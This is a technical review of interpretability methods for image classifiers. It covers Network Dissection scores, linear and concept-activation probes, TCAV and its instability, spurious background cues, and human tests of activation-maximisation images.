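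A larger factor doesn't mean that the self-supervised networks contain as much information as the supervised ones, though. If a self-supervised network's IoU rose from 0.01 to 0.055 and a supervised network's rose from 0.05 to 0.15, the first would have improved by a factor of 5.5 and the second by only 3, but the supervised network would still have a much higher IoU. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that probes detect correlations and not causal variables, so a successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the concept.

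Comparisons between networks also depend on the size of the activation maps. GoogLeNet's last convolutional layer scored below VGG's in segmentation, but its maps are 7 by 7, while VGG's are 14 by 14. An earlier GoogLeNet layer with 14 by 14 maps scored higher than VGG.

### Looking beyond the strongest images

Fong and Vedaldi also object to the study of single units because researchers usually illustrate a unit with the images that activate it most. Judged by those images alone, a unit that detects dogs in only a few photographs can look exactly like one that detects every dog.

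To see how common this is, Fong and Vedaldi calculated the IoU separately for each image. In Network Dissection's total over all images, a few large overlaps can hide many complete misses. For dogs and trains, the best single unit scored zero on many images containing the concept, often because none of its activations there exceeded the threshold. The threshold makes this likely because it leaves a conv5 unit so few active positions.

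They therefore proposed a different way to choose examples, which is to sort a concept's images by individual IoU, leave out those that score zero, and show one image from each tenth of the remaining list. For dogs and aeroplanes, the combination marked sensible regions in most of these images, even near the bottom of the list, while the single unit did so only in the higher tenths.

The test favours the single unit because it leaves out the zeros, which are the unit's worst failures. If a unit scores zero on 60 of 100 dog photographs, its weakest example comes from the other 40. Reporting the share of zeros, along with some images without dogs that strongly activate the unit, would help readers distinguish a dog detector from a unit that is active on a few dogs and much else.

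### Detector counts and accuracy on a new task

If the concepts in single units help a network, networks with more concept detectors might also do better on tasks they weren't trained for. Bau and colleagues tested this on action40, a dataset for recognising human actions. They trained a linear classifier, in effect a linear probe for actions, on the activations of each network's last convolutional layer. The classifier was a support vector machine, which keeps the boundary between classes as far as possible from the nearest examples.

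Networks with more unique object detectors tended to be more accurate. But the most accurate network, a ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet, had fewer unique object detectors than the ResNet-152 trained on Places365. Bau and colleagues suggest that which concepts a network detects also matters, and that those learned from ImageNet may suit action recognition better.

The correlation has other possible causes. The supervised and self-supervised networks formed two separate clusters, which can produce an overall correlation even if there is none within either cluster. Layer width could also contribute, since a wider layer has more units that might be detectors and gives the classifier more inputs. The rotation experiment also shows that this kind of accuracy doesn't require detectors, because a linear probe works equally well on a rotated layer.

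Newer networks don't show the same pattern. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) compared two vision transformers trained on class labels with four foundation models, which are networks trained on very large datasets for general use. CLIP and SigLIP learned from images with text, and DINOv2 and DINOv3 from images alone. The study used sparse autoencoders to find directions instead of testing single units. Instead of using Broden, it asked people to click where a direction would be active in a new image or to describe the direction in words.

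On the clicking task, where chance is 50, the larger supervised network scored 86. Among the foundation models, CLIP and DINOv3 scored about 80, and SigLIP and DINOv2 about 71. But the foundation models were more accurate when Colin and colleagues trained linear classifiers on each model's activations to recognise ImageNet classes. The supervised networks therefore led only in interpretability in 2026, whereas in 2017 they had more detectors and also did better on the new task.

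Colin and colleagues conclude that interpretability and performance are unrelated. The correlation between the clicking scores and ImageNet accuracy was −0.48, but with six networks it would need to be beyond about ±0.81 to be significant. The study is good evidence against a strong positive relationship but can't rule out a moderate negative one. The scores correlated much more strongly, at 0.91, with how tightly a direction's activity was confined to a small region.

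### Probes on newer networks

Researchers still use linear probes widely. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) applies them throughout models that combine an image network with a language model, not only to the image part. The results on newer networks complicate the earlier conclusions that deeper layers are better and that a concept has one direction.

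Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023), in *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions*, applied the segmentation probes of *Net2Vec* to six newer networks, including vision transformers and object detectors. They trained a separate probe for each image to distinguish the concept from that image's background. For a vision transformer, the mean IoU was 0.68 in the earliest layer they tested, 0.69 in the next and 0.55 in the last. For EfficientNet, a convolutional network, it fell from a peak of 0.67 to 0.55. These values are high partly because each probe only had to fit the image it was trained on. The drop in later layers differs from the steady improvement in Alain and Bengio's results. Mikriukov and colleagues suggest that a classifier doesn't need an object's exact location by the end, so its last layers may lose this information while making the class easier to read.

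By training one probe per image, Mikriukov and colleagues also saw how much a concept's direction varies between images. The directions for "car" fell into groups, such as nearby and distant cars, and some directions for cars, buses and trucks overlapped. A single probe trained on the whole collection averages over such groups, and they found that as few as 50 to 100 training images can be enough to lose the smaller ones.

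*Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) describes a similar problem on a larger scale. It tests whether a concept's direction stays the same when the conditions change, using 46 vision models and ten concepts, including number, age and object identity. The concepts had a linear structure in 99.1% of cases within one set of conditions, but their directions agreed between two sets of conditions better than a baseline in only 52.2% of 13,984 tests. A probe for "three" can therefore be highly accurate on the kind of image it was trained on and fail on another.

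## Checking what a concept probe has learned

A probe that recognises "three" in one kind of image but not in another has evidently learned something besides the number. Testing it on images that resemble the training images does not reveal this, because the probe can score well by using anything that usually appears with the concept. The error matters more when researchers use the probe's direction to explain why a network predicted a class.

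### From a probe to an explanation

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the concept activation vector (CAV). To find the CAV for "striped", a researcher collects photographs of striped things and random photographs, records a layer's activations for both, and trains a linear classifier to tell them apart. The CAV is the classifier's weight vector, scaled to length 1. It is perpendicular to the boundary between the two sets and points towards the striped examples.

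Testing with CAVs, or TCAV, measures whether a small step in this direction would raise the network's output for a class. Let z be an image's activations in the layer and h(z) the output for "zebra" that the later layers compute from them, before the softmax. The gradient ∇h(z) lists how fast this output changes as each activation rises. The sensitivity of image x to the CAV v is the directional derivative

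S(x) = ∇h(z) · v

In a layer with two activations, the CAV might be (0.8, 0.6). If a zebra photograph has the gradient (2, −1), its sensitivity is 1.6 − 0.6 = 1, so a step towards "striped" raises the zebra output. A second photograph with the gradient (0.5, −1) has a sensitivity of −0.2. The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra photographs whose sensitivity is positive. A score near 1 suggests that stripes count in favour of "zebra", a score near 0 that they count against it, and 0.5 that they have no consistent effect.

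Any two sets of images yield a CAV, even if both are random, so Kim and colleagues added a significance test. They retrained the CAV, typically 500 times, with a new set of random photographs each time, and used a t-test to check whether the average score differed from 0.5. In one layer of GoogLeNet, "dotted" had a high score for zebras but failed the test. "Striped" was the most important texture in the layers that passed.

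Kim et al. also checked TCAV scores against networks whose behaviour they could partly control. They trained four networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written into the image, and varied how often the caption was wrong. They then tested each network on photographs without captions to find out whether it relied on the picture or the caption. For cabs and cucumbers, the TCAV scores for the picture closely followed the accuracy on these photographs. By contrast, 50 people shown heat maps of the important pixels correctly identified whether the picture or the caption was more important only 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

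In a different test, Kim and colleagues trained a CAV for "CEO" and used it to sort photographs of stripes. The top three showed pinstripes, probably because the CEOs in the training photographs wore suits and the CAV learned clothing along with the job. The significance test can't detect this, because its 500 runs change the random photographs but keep the same concept photographs. Suits that appear in all the concept photographs affect every run alike.

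### Unstable scores

The significance test is also a poor guide to the size of an effect. If the scores from 500 runs have a standard deviation of 0.1, their average has a standard error of only 0.0045, so an average of 0.52 would differ significantly from 0.5.

CAVs and TCAV scores can differ a good deal between runs. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, proved that the variance of a CAV falls roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of random photographs. The variance of the TCAV score does not necessarily fall in the same way, because the score uses only the sign of each sensitivity. If a concept has almost no influence, its sensitivities are close to zero, and a tiny change in the CAV can flip the sign of many of them. A sensitivity of exactly zero counts as not positive, so a concept with no influence can receive the same score as one that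 opposes the class.

The problem is worst when only averaging and a single linear layer separate the chosen layer from the output. All images then have the same gradient, so the score from a single CAV is always 0 or 1, however weakly the concept influences the output.

Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) replace the yes-or-no count with a gradual one in *α-TCAV*. They divide each sensitivity by its standard error, estimated from the variation of the CAV, and convert the result into the probability that the true sensitivity is positive. An estimate of 0.2 with a standard error of 0.4 then counts as 0.69 instead of 1. They also recommend training one CAV on all available examples, since splitting them among many runs makes each CAV noisier. These changes deal with chance variation in the samples, but they would not correct a CAV that had learned to detect suits instead of CEOs.

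### Weights that cancel noise

A classifier's weights can point in the wrong direction even if it perfectly separates patches with a concept from patches without it. Suppose unit 1 responds to the concept and to brightness, while unit 2 responds only to brightness. Two patches without the concept have activations (0, 0) and (2, 2), and two with it have (1, 0) and (3, 2). The best classifier subtracts unit 2 from unit 1, because the difference is 0 without the concept and 1 with it. Its weights are proportional to (1, −1), although the concept has no effect on unit 2.

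Probe weights of (1, −1) can reverse a TCAV score. If the output for a class is z₁ + 2z₂, adding the concept raises z₁ by 1, and so raises the output by 1. But the sensitivity along (1, −1) is 1 − 2 = −1, so no image has positive sensitivity and the score is 0.

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, propose the Pattern-CAV, which for a concept that is either present or absent is the difference between two averages:

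v = (average activations with the concept) − (average activations without it)

In the example, the averages are (2, 1) and (1, 1), so the Pattern-CAV is (1, 0) and the TCAV score is 1, which is correct.

Pahde and colleagues tested this on pairs of images that differed only in the concept, such as a photograph of skin with and without an inserted timestamp. They used the change in activations within each pair as the true direction. Pattern-CAVs were closer to it than classifier weights were in all 13 convolutional layers of a VGG-16 and on three datasets. The classifiers were better at separating images with the concept from images without it, so Pahde and colleagues still recommend them for detecting a concept.

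The choice of concept direction affected how well retraining taught the VGG-16 to ignore the timestamp. Before retraining, 62% of the relevance that a heat-map method assigned to the image fell on the timestamp. Retraining reduced this share to between 54% and 60% with directions taken from classifier weights, depending on the type of classifier, and to 26% with the Pattern-CAV. In a ResNet-18 the choice made little difference, as the share was 28% with the Pattern-CAV and 29% with the classifiers.

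Averaging removes the influence of brightness in the example because brightness is the same on average with and without the concept, but it can't remove the influence of something that accompanies the concept. If nearly all photographs of horses show grass and most other photographs don't, the difference between the averages reflects grass as well as horses.

### Why 100 images can always be separated

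Such accompanying features are common in Broden. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke examined how much CAVs depend on these features, using 148 Broden objects and one late layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They trained each probe on 50 images with the object and 50 without, and tested it on 100 of each.

In a standard ResNet-50, this layer has 2,048 units with maps of 7 by 7, which makes 100,352 activations per image. Like Kim and colleagues, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues gave every one of them its own weight. To classify all the training images correctly, it is enough to find weights w that satisfy

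w · zᵢ = 1 for every image with the object, and w · zᵢ = −1 for every image without it

These are 100 equations with 100,352 unknowns. They have a solution unless the activations for one image are an exact weighted sum of those for the others, which is very unlikely for photographs. This is true for any labels, including random ones. Similarly, a straight line can separate any one of three points in a plane from the other two, unless all three lie on one line.

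All 148 probes separated their training images perfectly. This isn't evidence that they learned the concepts, and many other directions would separate the same images equally well. The training problem is still convex, but without a penalty on large weights it has no finite minimum, because larger weights always reduce the loss further. The direction a probe learns then depends on the optimisation program. Only a test on new images can show whether a probe has learned something general, and it still can't show whether the probe has learned the concept.

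### Probes trained without the concept

To demonstrate this last point, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained probes for an object without showing them a single image labelled with it. For "horse", the procedure was as follows:

1. Train a standard probe on 50 images with horses and 50 without.
2. Run it on more images without horses and collect 50 that it wrongly classifies as horses.
3. Train a second probe with these 50 false positives in place of the horses, against the original 50 images without horses.
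4. Test both probes on the same new images, half of which show horses.

(In the published algorithm, the line that trains the second probe lists the whole pool of extra images instead of the false positives, but the text makes clear which set they meant.)

Averaged over the 148 objects, the standard probes reached an accuracy of 81% and the false-positive probes 74%, with chance at 50%. The false-positive probes can only have learned features that the object shares with other images, so a probe can reach most of the standard accuracy without learning the concept. The false positives for "car" showed roads and buildings, and those for "building" often showed sky.

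The false positives for "dog" seemed to share features of living animals rather than of the background. A probe that responds to fur and legs has learned part of what a dog looks like, so its error is milder than that of a probe that mistakes a road for a car. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues call any feature spurious if it predicts the concept but isn't necessary for it, which covers both cases.

The directions of the two probes had a mean cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 for the probes for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear in the same rooms. This is weaker evidence than the accuracy, because both probes for an object used the same 50 images without it. If each direction were a difference between averages, and the positives were two unrelated random samples from the same collection as the negatives, the shared negatives alone would produce an expected cosine of about 0.5.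 Training the second probe against new negatives would remove this effect. The 74% accuracy doesn't have this problem, because positives chosen at random would give an accuracy of about 50% on new images.

The directions also contained some genuine information. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues calculated TCAV scores for "dog" across all 1,000 ImageNet classes. In one late layer, a step along the dog direction raised the output for dog breeds about 70% of the time, compared with close to 50% for most other classes. Several other late layers showed no clear peak for dogs, although probes usually become more accurate in later layers. The layer with the most accurate probe is therefore not necessarily the best one for explaining a class.

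### Replacing the background

A probe that relies on pasture to find horses should fail on a photograph of a horse on a beach. Because such photographs are rare, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues used Broden's outlines to replace the backgrounds of the test images with random images that don't contain the object. They called the accuracy on the altered images "hard accuracy".

The segmentation score measures where a probe's evidence comes from. Each position in the activation maps contributes the sum of its activations multiplied by the probe's weights, plus an equal share of the probe's constant. These contributions add up to the probe's output. The score is the share of the positive contributions that comes from positions on the object. For example, if four positions contribute 3, 1, 2 and −1, and the object covers the first two, the score is (3 + 1)/(3 + 1 + 2) = 0.67.

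The comparison covered five ways of finding a concept's direction. The segmentation method resembles the segmentation probes of *Net2Vec* and trains a direction so that the contribution at each position matches the object's outline. The mixed method averages the classifier's direction with the segmentation direction, and the joint method trains one direction for classification and segmentation together.

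| Method | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 0.829 | 0.551 | 0.161 |
| Pattern-CAV | 0.804 | 0.535 | 0.143 |
| Segmentation | 0.633 | 0.590 | 0.231 |
| Mixed | 0.831 | 0.571 | 0.193 |
| Joint | 0.815 | 0.544 | 0.147 |

The standard classifier's advantage over chance shrank from 0.329 to 0.051. The segmentation probe's accuracy fell only from 0.633 to 0.590, which was the highest hard accuracy but is still poor for a balanced test. This probe depends least on the background, but it does not detect objects well.

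The Pattern-CAV, which came closest to the true direction in the experiments of Pahde and colleagues, had the lowest hard accuracy here. The two results are compatible because Pahde and colleagues took their true directions from pairs that differ only in the concept, while Broden's objects appear in their usual surroundings, which remain in the average that a Pattern-CAV relies on. If 99 of 100 horse photographs show grass, the one exception barely changes the average, whereas a classifier can adjust its boundary to include it. Accordingly, the classifiers kept improving as the training set grew to 250 images of each kind, but the Pattern-CAVs did not.

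The image editing may partly explain the low hard accuracies. A cut-out horse on a random background has unnatural edges and lighting, which may disturb the network's activations regardless of what the probe has learned. If the new background lowers every image's output below the probe's threshold, the probe will classify them all as "absent" and its accuracy will be 0.5, even if horses still get higher outputs than other images. Reporting the AUC as well would reveal this, since it depends only on how the outputs rank the images. The network's own accuracy on the altered images would show how much the editing disturbs it.

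The segmentation scores need a baseline too. If a probe's positive contributions were spread evenly over the image, its score would equal the share of the image that the object covers. A score of 0.161 would be no better than chance for an object that covers 16% of the image. Differences between methods are easier to interpret because all of them were tested on the same objects.

A third measure, augmentation robustness, is harder to use. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues flipped each image, removed its colour, added noise or replaced its background, and recorded the change in activations Δz. For a direction v of length 1, the measure is

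R = 1 − average of |v · Δz| / ‖Δz‖

The robustness score equals 1 if the changes are always perpendicular to the direction. The classifier scored 0.989 for flipping and 0.938 for new backgrounds. However, a high score is no evidence that a direction represents the concept, because a random direction in 100,352 dimensions is almost perpendicular to any given change and would score about 0.997, higher than any of the five methods scored on any of the four changes.

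### One weight per unit

A probe with a separate weight for every position has to learn to detect horses on the left and on the right separately. With 50 photographs of horses, some positions will have few examples, and the probe can easily rely on accidental patterns in how the photographs were composed. The classifiers for "building" often relied on the upper corners of the image, perhaps because sky there indicates that a photograph was taken outdoors.

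Pooling prevents this by adding up each unit's activation map before training, so that the probe has one weight per unit. This reduces the 100,352 weights to 2,048. It also makes the CAV a direction in the usual sense of a weighted combination of units, as in the classification probes of *Net2Vec*. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues repeated their comparison with pooling:

| Method, with pooling | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score |
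|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 0.848 | 0.571 | 0.186 |
| Pattern-CAV | 0.823 | 0.539 | 0.155 |
| Segmentation | 0.728 | 0.607 | 0.225 |
| Mixed | 0.848 | 0.586 | 0.205 |
| Joint | 0.821 | 0.547 | 0.152 |

Although the probes had 49 times fewer weights, every value rose except the segmentation method's segmentation score. That score fell from 0.231 to 0.225, which is about as much as scores vary between runs. The gain makes sense for a convolutional network, because its units apply the same weights at every position in the image. But pooling can't remove the background, and 2,048 weights are more than enough to separate 100 images.

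### What pixel labels add

The difference between the classifier and the segmentation probe also helps explain why ordinary probes and alignment scores disagree. If every photograph of a car showed a road and no other photograph did, a probe trained on image-level labels could detect cars perfectly using a direction that responds only to road. That direction's alignment score for "car" would be 0, because its mask would never overlap the cars. Relying on the background therefore lowers a direction's Network Dissection score, even when it improves an ordinary probe's accuracy.

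Pixel labels only partly prevent a unit from being credited for responding to an object's surroundings. At the detector threshold of 0.04, a unit can pass with four fifths of its mask outside the object. A unit that is active on the object may also respond to the surroundings, since its receptive field extends beyond the object. Pixel labels also favour features that cover much of an object over features that may identify it better but cover little of it, such as a car's wheels. In the images that Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues generated from the probe directions, and in the photographs that best matched those directions, the segmentation probe for "car" favoured shiny metal, which is spread over the whole car, while the classifier favoured wheels and roads.

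These results come from one network and mainly one layer, and the concepts tested were objects that people can outline. They don't show how probes for "striped" or "red" behave, or how much it would help to penalise the weights or train on thousands of images. *ConEx* (2026) builds its CAVs from segmented regions instead of whole photographs. It uses regions of other concepts as the negatives and takes the difference between the two averages. This should reduce the influence of the background, although the CAV could still capture a region's texture instead of the concept.

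### Correlations in the test images

Even a perfect direction can lead to a false explanation if the concept and the class occur together in the images a researcher uses for the analysis. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues demonstrated this in *ICON decomposition* (2026) with a VGG-16 trained to recognise skin diseases. They inserted a picture of a microscope lens into photographs they used to examine the network but not into its training images, so the network can't have learned to rely on the lens. They then increased the correlation between the lens and melanoma from 0.30 to 0.94.

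A linear probe assigned more importance to the lens as the correlation rose, up to 12% of the total across all tested concepts. CAV-based scores were high throughout, for both classifier weights and Pattern-CAVs. All three methods rated a concept as important to the network because it was visible in the images and could be read from the activations.

Rane and colleagues' method, ICON, instead divides the variation in a layer's activations among all the concepts and the class together. If two of them could explain the same variation, ICON assigns it to the one that contributes more. It gave the lens less than 1% in the last two layers of this network. In networks trained on images with the lens, the lens's share of the output rose to 43% as it became more common in the melanoma images. However, ICON can't distinguish between two concepts that always appear together.

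Researchers can also add a concept's vector to the activations of an image that lacks the concept, and compare the effect with that of real images that contain it. *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models (2026)* did this for six vision-language models and reports a match above 0.85, where 1 is perfect, for most concept categories. This shows that the vector affects the model much as the real images do, but if those images also share a background, the vector may reproduce the effects of both the concept and the background.

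### What to report with a probe

- The source and number of the images with and without the concept, and how they differ from the images on which the network will be used. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) identifies a mismatch between the two as a cause of unfaithful concept directions.
- The layer, the fitting method, any penalty on the weights, and whether the probe has one weight per unit or one per position. Results from neighbouring layers belong here too, since *Explaining Explainability* (2024) found that CAVs for the same concept can lead to conflicting conclusions in different layers.
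- Accuracy on new images, next to that of a probe on an untrained copy of the network and that of a false-positive probe with its own set of negatives.
- Accuracy and AUC on images without the concept's usual surroundings. Real photographs are best, such as horses on beaches and empty pastures. For edited images, the report should include the network's own accuracy on them.
- The segmentation score, if outlines exist, together with the share of the image that the concept covers.
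- The images without the concept that the probe scores highest, so that readers can judge whether it has confused dogs with cats or cars with roads.
- For TCAV, the size of the sensitivities as well as their signs, and how much the score varies when the researcher resamples the concept images and not only the random ones.
- The correlations between the concept, the class and other likely concepts in the images used for the explanation.

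## Generating images that maximise a unit and testing them on people

Alignment scores and concept probes start from labelled images, so they can only find concepts that someone has thought to label. In activation maximisation, a researcher instead generates an image that activates the unit as strongly as possible and then decides what it shows. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, trace the method to a 2009 paper by Erhan and colleagues, who suggested that the pattern with the strongest response could be a good first description of what a unit does. More than ten years passed before anyone measured how well such images help people predict the behaviour of units inside a network.

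### From random noise to a picture

Let a(x) be a unit's activation on an image x, averaged over the activation map. The researcher starts with random noise and repeatedly changes every pixel a little:

x ← x + η ∇a(x)

The gradient ∇a(x) gives how fast the activation changes with each pixel value, and η sets the step size. Unlike in training, the weights stay fixed and the pixels change.

Suppose an image has only two pixels, with values between 0 and 1, and a unit computes 2x₁ − x₂. At (0.5, 0.5) the activation is 0.5 and the gradient is (2, −1). A step with η = 0.1 leads to (0.7, 0.4), where the activation is 1. Further steps lead to (1, 0), where the activation reaches 2, the highest possible within the limits. The final image shows the pattern the unit responds to, a bright pixel next to a dark one.

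In a real network, this plain version usually produces something that looks like noise, because an image has so many pixels. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If a unit were a simple weighted sum of these values, with weights averaging 0.01 in size, changing every value by 0.01 in the right direction would raise the activation by about 15 without anyone noticing the change. A clearly visible pattern that covered 1% of the image and changed its values by 0.5 would add only about 7.5. Gradient ascent therefore tends to produce faint patterns spread over the whole image, much like the tiny changes that can make a network misclassify a photograph.

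Researchers suppress these patterns in several ways. A regulariser subtracts a penalty from the activation, such as one for large differences between neighbouring pixels. Random transformations shift or rotate the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that look much the same after the change build up. Shifting a chequerboard of single-pixel squares sideways by one pixel turns it into its own negative, so a step at one position undoes a step at the other, while a stripe 20 pixels wide hardly changes and continues to build up.

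Generative priors restrict the search further. Instead of changing the pixels directly, the researcher changes the input of a second network that has learned to produce realistic images. For deeper networks, Fel and colleagues (2023) instead fixed the strength of each spatial frequency at its average in natural photographs and optimised only how the frequencies line up. All these constraints make the images easier to recognise, but they make it harder to tell which features come from the unit. A generator trained on photographs of cats may add whiskers to an image for a unit that responds only to fur.

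A single image can miss some of what a unit responds to, so researchers often generate several at once and add a term that rewards differences between them.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) found in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* that image-generation settings tuned for GoogLeNet often failed on other networks, and that even two units in the same layer could need different settings. For each unit, they searched for the largest weight on the diversity term at which the images still activated the unit at least as strongly as any photograph in the dataset. Each batch of images took between two and 90 minutes on a graphics processor.

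The same procedure gave no coherent images for vision transformers. Ghiasi and colleagues had published a version that did, but it added large-scale noise to the image, without which the results were unintelligible. Zimmermann and colleagues considered this version effectively a random search and left generated images for transformers out of their tests.

### Features without a name

Unlike Network Dissection, activation maximisation can reveal a feature that nobody has labelled. One unit seemed to Mu and Andreas to detect vertical rails, which have no label in Broden. An image generated to maximise that unit's activation might show the rails.

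Generating images might also separate features that usually appear together. Zimmermann and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to feathers. The natural images that activate it most strongly would mainly show birds, so a person couldn't tell whether the unit responds to feathers, beaks or the sky behind them. A generated image doesn't have to include the beaks or the sky.

Activation maximisation doesn't provide a concept name or a score for a unit. People have to interpret the images themselves, and one person may see fur where another sees grass. The unit's activation can't serve as a score, because the procedure can push it higher than any photograph does, even if the resulting image means nothing to people. Experiments can provide a score by measuring how often people correctly predict a unit's response after seeing the images.

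### Matching photographs to a unit

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested this with GoogLeNet. Ten participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it very little. They then had to choose which of two new photographs, one from each end of the unit's activation range, would activate it strongly. In some trials the reference images were natural exemplars, and in others they came from the method described in *Feature Visualization*.

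Participants were right 82% of the time with generated images and 92% with natural exemplars, which Borowski and colleagues had included only as a baseline. Participants were also more confident with natural exemplars and answered about 3.7 seconds faster. Without any reference images, their accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing.

In a second experiment with 23 people, the gap was larger, at 72% against 91%. With only one strongly activating image per unit, the figures were 64% and 73%. People who knew about convolutional networks did no better than those who didn't. Choosing units that *Feature Visualization* had presented as particularly interpretable made no significant difference either, so a poor choice of units probably doesn't explain the result.

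Natural exemplars may have an unfair advantage when the test images are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues defend this choice because the purpose is to explain how a network responds to natural images. This is reasonable, but people can pass the test without knowing what the unit responds to. Someone who sees nine birds as examples and then picks the photograph with a bird will answer correctly for a unit that detects feathers, even if they think it detects beaks.

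### Covering part of a photograph

Generated images are supposed to isolate what causes a unit to activate, so they should have an advantage in a test that requires people to know that cause. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) designed such a test in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activates a unit of GoogLeNet and covered a different square of 90 by 90 pixels in each. In one copy, they placed the square where it reduced the activation most, and in the other where it left the activation highest. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more.

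The study recruited 323 people online and compared five conditions, with 50 participants in each. Accuracy was 60% without reference images and 67% with generated ones. It was between 66% and 67% with natural exemplars, with a mixture of both, and with exemplars blurred outside the most important region. Only the condition without references differed significantly from the others. Two of the researchers also took the test and got similar results, so inattention can't be the main reason for the low scores.

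*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey, defines the utility of an explanation as people's accuracy with it minus their accuracy without it, which lets us compare the two tasks. For generated images, the utility is 7 percentage points in the covering task and about 32 in the first matching experiment, if we take accuracy without references in that experiment as 50%. For natural exemplars, it is 6 or 7 points in the covering task and about 42 in the matching experiment. Both kinds of image therefore helped people much more with recognising similar photographs than with identifying which part of a photograph mattered.

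Accuracy on the covering task starts at 60% because people can often guess the answer from the photograph alone, for instance by assuming that the main object matters more than the sky. The task may also be hard for reasons unrelated to the reference images, since covering a square may remove only part of a large pattern or disturb the network in other ways. But these difficulties are the same for every kind of reference image, so they don't explain why generated images had no advantage.

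### From GoogLeNet to newer networks

Both experiments used only GoogLeNet, for which researchers had developed the visualisation method. In the 2023 study, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the matching task with nine networks: GoogLeNet, a ResNet-50, a wider version of it, another ResNet-50 trained to resist tiny changes to the image, a DenseNet, a ConvNeXt, a vision transformer, and a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer trained on images with text, as CLIP is. The networks had from 6.8 million to 89 million weights, and their training sets had from about 1 million to 400 million images.

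The study aimed to test 84 randomly chosen units per network and covered 767 in all. It collected more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 people, and 76,000 of those responses passed the quality checks. About 30 people judged each unit, and the unit's score is the share of their choices that were correct.

With natural exemplars, the score was around 80% for every network. No newer network did better than GoogLeNet, and the vision transformers and ConvNeXt did slightly worse, although most differences between networks weren't significant. Natural exemplars helped more than generated images for all seven networks tested with both. Generated images worked better for the ResNet trained to resist tiny changes than for the ordinary one, which fits the explanation of why plain gradient ascent produces noise, but natural exemplars were still much more helpful for that ResNet.

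The experiment was large enough to detect a difference of 10 percentage points. In a pilot study, the standard deviation of scores across units was 15 points. With that variation, the difference between two networks with 84 units each has a standard error of about 2.3 points. The study therefore rules out a large improvement in newer networks, but it could easily have missed a true difference of 3 or 4 points.

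The 80% accuracy also applies only to extreme images. For each unit, Zimmermann and colleagues drew the strongly activating references from the top 180 of nearly 1.3 million training images and the strongly activating test images from the next 20, so both came from the top 0.02%. For two ResNets, they repeated the task with less extreme test images, first from the 99th percentile at the strong end and the corresponding level at the weak end. Although the strong test image still activated the unit more than 99% of all images do, accuracy fell sharply with natural exemplars and almost to chance with generated images. With natural exemplars, it fell further at the 95th percentile.

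The units that scored best on extreme images often weren't the best in the harder test. A good score on extreme images is therefore weak evidence of how well people understand the rest of a unit's range. Fong and Vedaldi had already raised the same problem for concept detectors, using examples from across the range of a unit's IoU.

The harder test might be unfair if a unit responded to one thing at its highest activations and another below them. Zimmermann and colleagues found no sign of separate peaks in the distribution of activations, but that isn't conclusive, since a unit's meaning can change gradually without producing a second peak. La Rosa and colleagues found different labels in different activation ranges. Such changes would make the test harder for reasons unrelated to image quality.

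### How a generated image can mislead

Geirhos and colleagues investigated whether generated images reflect how a network processes photographs. They showed that someone with access to a network can change its visualisations while barely affecting its ordinary behaviour. They added units to GoogLeNet that react differently to photographs and to generated images. This changed the generated images for all its output units, but reduced its ImageNet accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In a ResNet-50, they made the generated images for all 512 units of a layer nearly identical without any loss of accuracy.

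This matters if an auditor relies on images from a network that someone else trained, but it doesn't show that the images from an unaltered network are wrong. Geirhos and colleagues therefore also examined an ordinary GoogLeNet. They used its output units because each is known to stand for one class. If an image generated for "cat" shows the features the network uses to recognise cats, it should activate many of the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do.

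For each layer, they calculated how similarly two images activate the units and placed the result on a scale:

(similarity of generated image to photographs of its class − similarity between classes) / (similarity within a class − similarity between classes)

For example, suppose the similarity is 0.30 for two photographs of cats, 0.20 for a cat and an aeroplane, and 0.21 for a generated cat and a photographed one. The result is (0.21 − 0.20)/(0.30 − 0.20) = 0.1, so the generated cat is hardly more like a real cat than an aeroplane is. In GoogLeNet, the values were close to 0 in the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third.

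Differences in the earliest layers might be harmless, since a generated image can have unnatural colours and still show the right shape. The low values in the middle layers are less likely to be harmless, because many units there respond to textures and parts of objects. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that the images don't explain how the network processes photographs. Their evidence covers one visualisation method and the output units for ten classes in one network, so the conclusion may not hold equally for the intermediate units that people were tested on. Still, the differences in processing may be one reason natural exemplars helped people more.

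Geirhos and colleagues' last argument is mathematical and applies to any method based on extreme images. If a person knows the images with the lowest and highest activation, and both values, guessing the midpoint of those values for every other image gives an error of at most half the range. They prove that, for neural networks in general, no way of predicting activations from the two images can guarantee a smaller error.

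Two simple functions show why. Both take a number x between 0 and 1, with a minimum of 0 at x = 0 and a maximum of 1 at x = 1. The first stays at 0 until x = 0.5 and then rises steadily to 1. The second rises steadily to 1 at x = 0.5 and stays there. Someone who knows only the two extremes can't tell the functions apart. At x = 0.5 the first is 0 and the second is 1, so any prediction there will be wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them.

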